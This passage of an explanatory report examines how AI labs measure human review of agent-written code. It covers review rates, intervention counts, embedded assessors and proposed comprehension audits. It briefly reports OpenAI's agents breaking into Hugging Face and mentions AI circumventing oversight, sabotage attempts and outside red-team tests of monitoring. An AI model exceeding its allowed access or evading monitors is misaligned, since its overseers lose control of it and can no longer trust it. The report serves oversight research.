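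Time tracking raises the clearest privacy concern because software observes what employees do all day. Chan and colleagues propose publishing only averages and medians across all researchers. This would hide individuals' data from readers but not from their employer. Tracking also misses thinking done away from the screen and can't measure mental effort, which might increase even as a researcher spends less time on review.

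The other metrics are sensitive for commercial and security reasons. A detailed permission list could show an attacker where nobody is checking. A broad summary, such as "AI cannot change production code by itself", would reveal much less. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some results only with auditors or government officials.

Inconsistent definitions would make published figures hard to compare even if every company shared them. Chan and colleagues give an example in which one company counts a quick glance as human review and another counts only a detailed audit. In the invented retrospective, the same 1,000 changes have a review rate of 60% under the first definition and 20% under the second. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect data under a common protocol. A company could also publish the rate at each level of review, so that readers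 can apply their own definition.

### Review as the slowest step

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company warned that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review had already become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed.

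Companies are under pressure to review less because the time people spend on review limits how much faster agents can make a project. For example, a project might take 100 hours, 80 to build and 20 for people to review. If agents build eight times as fast, the total falls to 30 hours. Doubling the agents' speed from there would save only five more hours, while halving the review time would save ten.

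Anthropic's response includes a Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. Chan and colleagues propose this kind of retrospective, but Anthropic's is narrow. It includes only bugs that got past the checks in place at the time, so it shows what machine review could add to those checks, not whether it could replace them. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

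### Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much research and development AI performs, how well people and systems oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that Anthropic will publish such measures regularly.

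The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, measured on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. According to the definition quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". On the same scale, AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

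Human approval is therefore part of the category's definition, but the figure doesn't establish that people reviewed all of that 26%. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, and it is easier to detect that a researcher accepted a result than whether the researcher read it. Strictly, a task whose output nobody examined doesn't fit the definition, because nobody supervised it. If the 26% includes many such tasks, it overstates human involvement and so understates how far the work is automated.

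Bodkin and colleagues make the related objection that a person can supervise and approve work in this sense without understanding it. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who in July placed Anthropic on the third step of his scale of AI adoption, where development is automated and people manage only the exceptions. If he is right, the required review rate for much of this work is low by design.

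### Interventions and automated monitoring

OpenAI published its own figures eleven days before the Reuters report. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who spent two hours of an eight-hour day on review would have just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI doesn't say how long its researchers spend on review.

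OpenAI's count of interventions is the closest thing to a review figure. In the six months before publication, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic reported in its February study of agent autonomy that, among its own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

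Like the interruptions in Anthropic's telemetry, these counts don't show how much people read. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest published proxy for staff understanding, but note that it can't distinguish people who understood the code from people who only reacted to its output or failures. The fall in Anthropic's figure could reflect better agents, as the rising success rate suggests, people watching less closely, or both.

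Some researchers describe the second possibility. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One person's account can't establish how common this is, but it is more direct evidence about whether people read the code than any of the companies' percentages.

Both companies also use automated systems to watch their agents. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring coverage after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but doesn't say what share of agent actions the monitors now cover. Outsiders have tested these systems. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, in work published in March. In October METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with an employee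 of the research organisation Redwood Research. That test also found new weaknesses.

These exercises resemble another metric that Chan and colleagues propose, the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight systems detect. They are useful evidence about machine monitoring but don't show whether people read what agents send them for approval.

OpenAI's post contains no human review rate. None of the metrics that Bodkin and colleagues list for the two companies compares the review a policy requires with the review people carry out. Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits on automated research. A reader can learn that AI does much more of the work than it did a year ago, but can't tell whether human review has kept up with what the companies' own rules require.

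### Assessors inside the companies

Companies would collect most of these metrics themselves, and outsiders would struggle to verify them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. One remedy is to let independent assessors work inside the company.

In September Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as those Anthropic had just published. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

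Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR used about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees for its first large assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It did not assess whether people review what agents do, but a study of that would need the same kind of access to internal data and employees.

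According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust much of METR's judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

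Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on a private version of Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

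OpenAI has agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Whether any of them could measure the review gap depends on that scope, because an assessor limited to testing a model would not see approval logs.

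An assessor with access to the logs could draw a random sample of actions that the permission list says a person must approve, check each for a reviewer's decision, and ask some of the reviewers what they had examined. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Brundage and others for four levels of assurance in AI auditing, in which auditors from the second level up would have deep access for months and the authority to interview staff about how processes work in practice. The assessor could then publish the required, recorded and effective rates without publishing the permission list. Competitors and attackers could learn little from these three percentages, so a company would have a weaker case for redacting them than it has for technical evidence.

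### What the law asks companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act directly covers internal use. The clause that Chan and colleagues quote requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer can comply by describing its approach, without providing a permission list, a review rate or a count of defects. It could therefore accurately describe a strict approval process even if its staff mostly approve actions without reviewing them.

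Other states have followed with their own laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026.

OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The public would then learn how fast automation is advancing, but not how closely people check the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The metrics they consider most promising for this reporting are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They leave permission lists and oversight retrospectives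 to the companies, so a regulator that followed their advice would learn about human review mainly from what staff say about a few major decisions.

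## Comprehension audits: asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies using agents in AI research undergo comprehension audits, a harder test than a staff survey in which people judge their own diligence. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice and without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work until somebody could.

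This standard is stricter than the effective review rate, which counts an action as examined even if the reviewer misunderstood it.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditors examine a "contribution", a meaningful unit of research or development that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution can contain many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, no matter how much agents did.

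The auditors need specialist technical knowledge, and the company would introduce them to its systems much as it does new staff. They would follow code changes, experiments and planned releases, with a limit on how many audits they can hold in a given period. They can choose work at random, or because it is important, it is new, or something suggests that nobody looked at it closely.

An organisation should report random audits separately from targeted ones. Suppose auditors find two failures in 20 random audits and eight in 20 audits of work that looked suspicious. The combined failure rate is 25%, but the random audits suggest that only about 10% of all contributions would fail.

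Auditors can drop a suspicious case and write a short "screening report" instead if the records show good evidence of understanding or the risk is low. They can't drop a case they drew at random to meet a sampling requirement, because they could then remove the work that people understood best and make the failure rate look too high.

### The meeting

The auditors first read the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then announce the audit and check who should attend. Bodkin and colleagues say the notice period should be too short for people to catch up on what they didn't know, but don't specify a length.

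The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Tier | What contributors must be able to explain |
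|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team worked as it did |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of models, only as far as the field understands them |

The lowest tier allows for the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. Contributors can still explain how they trained it, what they tested and what went wrong.

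The auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is acceptable in everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass if the gap is in a less critical area or exists because a colleague recently left. It fails if it lacks significant understanding of even one important thing.

### What questions can find

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request in the normal time. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens when an experiment stops early, and the leader replies that the system leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished experiment could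 win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

The team was wrong about how its own system worked, and this came to light only because the auditor could ask a follow-up question. An approval log for this project would look perfect. Response times could show that a reviewer had the page open long enough to read it, and comments could show that the reviewer had something to say, but none of these records would reveal the team's misunderstanding.

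In the other case, an engineer can't explain an odd test result and gives a poor reason for ignoring it. The team still passes because the engineer knows what happened, can list the likely causes and admits the weakness when questioned. The auditors recommend more careful analysis. A pass therefore means that people understand their work, even if the work is flawed.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that organizations keep collecting the easier measures: how precisely people instruct agents, how much they question them, how long they inspect the output, how accurate the documentation is, and how often people review code and comment on it. But they treat these only as signals of where to look. Nobody knows what level of any of them indicates adequate understanding. Comments, for example, can hold steady while reviewers stop following the design. In the fictional case, the auditors chose the team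 because its output had tripled while comments per line fell. That was a good reason to question the team, but it couldn't show whether people understood what they had approved.

Because any responsible person may answer the audit's questions, a team can pass when the author understands the code but the colleague who approved it never opened it. To check its review gap, an organisation would have to question the approver separately about the particular changes that person approved.

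### What follows a failure

After a failed audit, the company must pause releases that depend on the contribution, including internal ones. A senior executive is responsible for closing the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check the result before the restrictions end. A conditional pass also has a deadline, but the responsible manager handles it.

After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If a team postpones the meeting past the time limit, its work goes on hold as if the team had failed. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since the team would have time to study for a second one.

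The metrics that AI companies publish carry no such consequences.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample, so they need to know how likely it is to reveal a problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f. The chance that all of n independent audits end in a pass is (1 − f)^n, which gives:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

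With a failure rate of 10% and 22 audits, the chance that every team passes is 0.9^22, or just under 10%. The auditors therefore have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. To find the number of audits for a chosen probability p, rearrange the formula and round up:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Bodkin and colleagues give the results for failure rates of 25%, 10% and 5%. The last two rows use the same formula for rarer failures.

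| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

When failures are rare, the number of audits needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one is roughly 2.3 ÷ f, where f is the failure rate. At two audits a week, the 22 audits needed for a 10% failure rate take 11 weeks, and the 230 needed for a 1% rate take more than two years. Random audits are therefore good at revealing that people across a company no longer understand their own work, but poor at finding the one team in a hundred with that problem, so auditors have to rely on warning signs to find rare failures.

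Even if all 22 teams pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that an audit detects every gap. If auditors notice only 70% of gaps, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and they need 32 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that auditors draw each contribution independently. Suppose one of ten equally productive teams understands none of its work and the other nine understand all of theirs. If the auditors save effort by picking five teams and holding all 22 audits there, they have only a 50% chance of including that team.

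### Does using AI reduce understanding?

The case for audits is stronger if people who delegate work to AI understand that work less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

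The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The scores differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill that reviewers need, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. They suggest that people without AI learned from their mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one in the AI group.

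Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the difference may reflect the people more than the method. Still, a record of who wrote the code would look much the same for both groups.

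Shen and Tamkin did the work through an Anthropic research programme, though the result does little to help sell coding tools. They studied people learning something new for an hour, not whether experts come to understand systems they already know less well. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers thought it did. The participants also didn't use agents, which Shen and Tamkin expect to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user.

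*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested people under conditions closer to those of an audit. Its 35 participants wrote one small program themselves and produced another with an AI chatbot, without knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then put errors into both programs. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

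*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students with AI averaged 89% on a programming assignment, compared with 69% for those without it. At a later test, however, 41% of the students with AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling code isn't the same as understanding it, but someone who remembers none of it will struggle to explain it in a meeting.

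However, Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. The comparison most relevant to agents comes from another experiment they cite, in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. These experiments make it plausible that professional AI researchers working on a project for months would fail audits, but they don't show how many would, because none involved such people.

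### A threshold for understanding

Even if AI reduces people's understanding, they may keep enough of it to oversee the work. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". In their account, a person above the threshold can check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a vigilant operator may notice that something is wrong but still not know how to fix it.

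Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. As long as everything works, the AI makes up for what people no longer understand, and nobody notices the loss. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, and by then they can't. If this is right, a falling number of incidents would be poor evidence that people remain in control, and organisations would have to test understanding before anything went wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest periodic checks without AI, such as diagnosing a planted bug or tracing the cause of a past incident.

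Lin and colleagues' argument is theoretical. They offer no measurements showing a sudden collapse and no figure for the threshold, which they expect each field to define. Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with grades and consequences, but their pass mark also depends on the judgement of auditors, who use a scoring guide that nobody has tried on real teams.

### Cramming and forgetting

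People might study the work once they hear an audit is coming. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can go off their list of questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. Auditors also look for records from the time of the decision and count missing documents against the team. Bodkin and colleagues add that people have less reason to cheat if failing the audit can't harm their careers.

Rules against using AI need enforcement. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording screens. A live meeting with follow-up questions should be harder to cheat in than an online quiz, though a remote meeting would need similar precautions.

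Forgetting creates the opposite error. The audit is meant to measure what people understood when they approved the work, but it tests what they can explain now. Someone who understood a decision in March may explain it poorly in September. Auditing recent work would reduce this problem, and written reasons for important decisions would help distinguish people who forgot from those who never understood.

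### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

An auditor who depends on a company for income, data or access to its models has a reason not to fail the company's teams. An internal auditor may face pressure from managers who want a release to go ahead. Bodkin and colleagues favour compulsory external audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor, a separate board checks the auditors' work, and new people rotate in.

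No such arrangement exists yet. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement with the companies, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that auditors in this position may not be free to call out failures. The conflict of interest is stronger here than in most safety research because a failing grade would delay a product. There are also few leading AI companies, so an auditor who loses access to one can't easily replace it.

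### Who takes the blame

Managers may set targets that make it impossible for an engineer to keep up with the agents, and the engineer may then take the blame for not understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audit assesses the team, and that if the team fails, managers must not punish anyone and an executive has to fix the problem. They would also make allowances for nerves, disability and limited fluency in the language.

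These protections may be hard to maintain. The contributors' own managers receive the report and know who was in the room when the release stopped. A rule against formal discipline can't easily prevent a manager from letting that meeting influence promotions. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that if a job gives people no realistic chance to understand what they approve, responsibility should move to those who designed the job. An audit could support such a finding by recording how many agent runs each person was supposed to supervise.

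Reviewers may also be more thorough if they expect to be questioned. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### If machines review better than people

The most fundamental objection is that human understanding may no longer be necessary. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than human testers did, and the Claude Code team already merges some changes that no person has reviewed. If machine review catches more faults, stopping a release because an engineer can't explain the code could delay improvements without making anything safer.

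Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown machine review to be adequate for automated AI research. The systems that monitor agents are also software that somebody has to understand. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the requirement until a company can present a strong safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough without human oversight. Lin and colleagues add that better AI can make the problem worse, because people get less practice at dealing with failures.

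The disagreement is about what human understanding is for. If its purpose is only to catch faulty changes, an organisation should compare catch rates and use whichever reviewer does better. But people also have to decide whether a line of research should continue, and take over if several AI systems share the same mistake. A high catch rate on known kinds of fault doesn't show that anyone could do either. However, nobody has shown that teams who pass a comprehension audit make better decisions or recover faster, which the proposal depends on.

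### A pilot that has not yet happened

The October 2026 paper reports no pilot, and no AI company appears to have announced one by early December. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues describe, two external auditors would spend about two weeks learning the company's systems and then hold two audits a week, for a total of 22. The company would not have to stop anything because of the results.

The estimated time is about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the company's staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. This excludes the time the company spends introducing the auditors and giving them access. The staff time is small for a large laboratory. Expert auditors are scarcer, and at the same rate, the 230 audits needed to find rare failures would take more than 10,000 hours of their time.

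Failures may be too rare for the pilot to measure, so the auditors would also count minor gaps in understanding. They would grade each team independently before comparing grades, with a target of at least 90% agreement. That target is easy to meet if nearly every team passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of teams at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. The pilot should therefore also report how often the auditors agreed on the teams that at least one of them marked down.

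Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the audit missed gaps in their understanding. The company could help resolve this with a version of the planted test, in which a few volunteers who had no part in a project study it for two days and pose as its contributors. If the auditors passed them, that would show that two days' notice is enough to cram for an audit.
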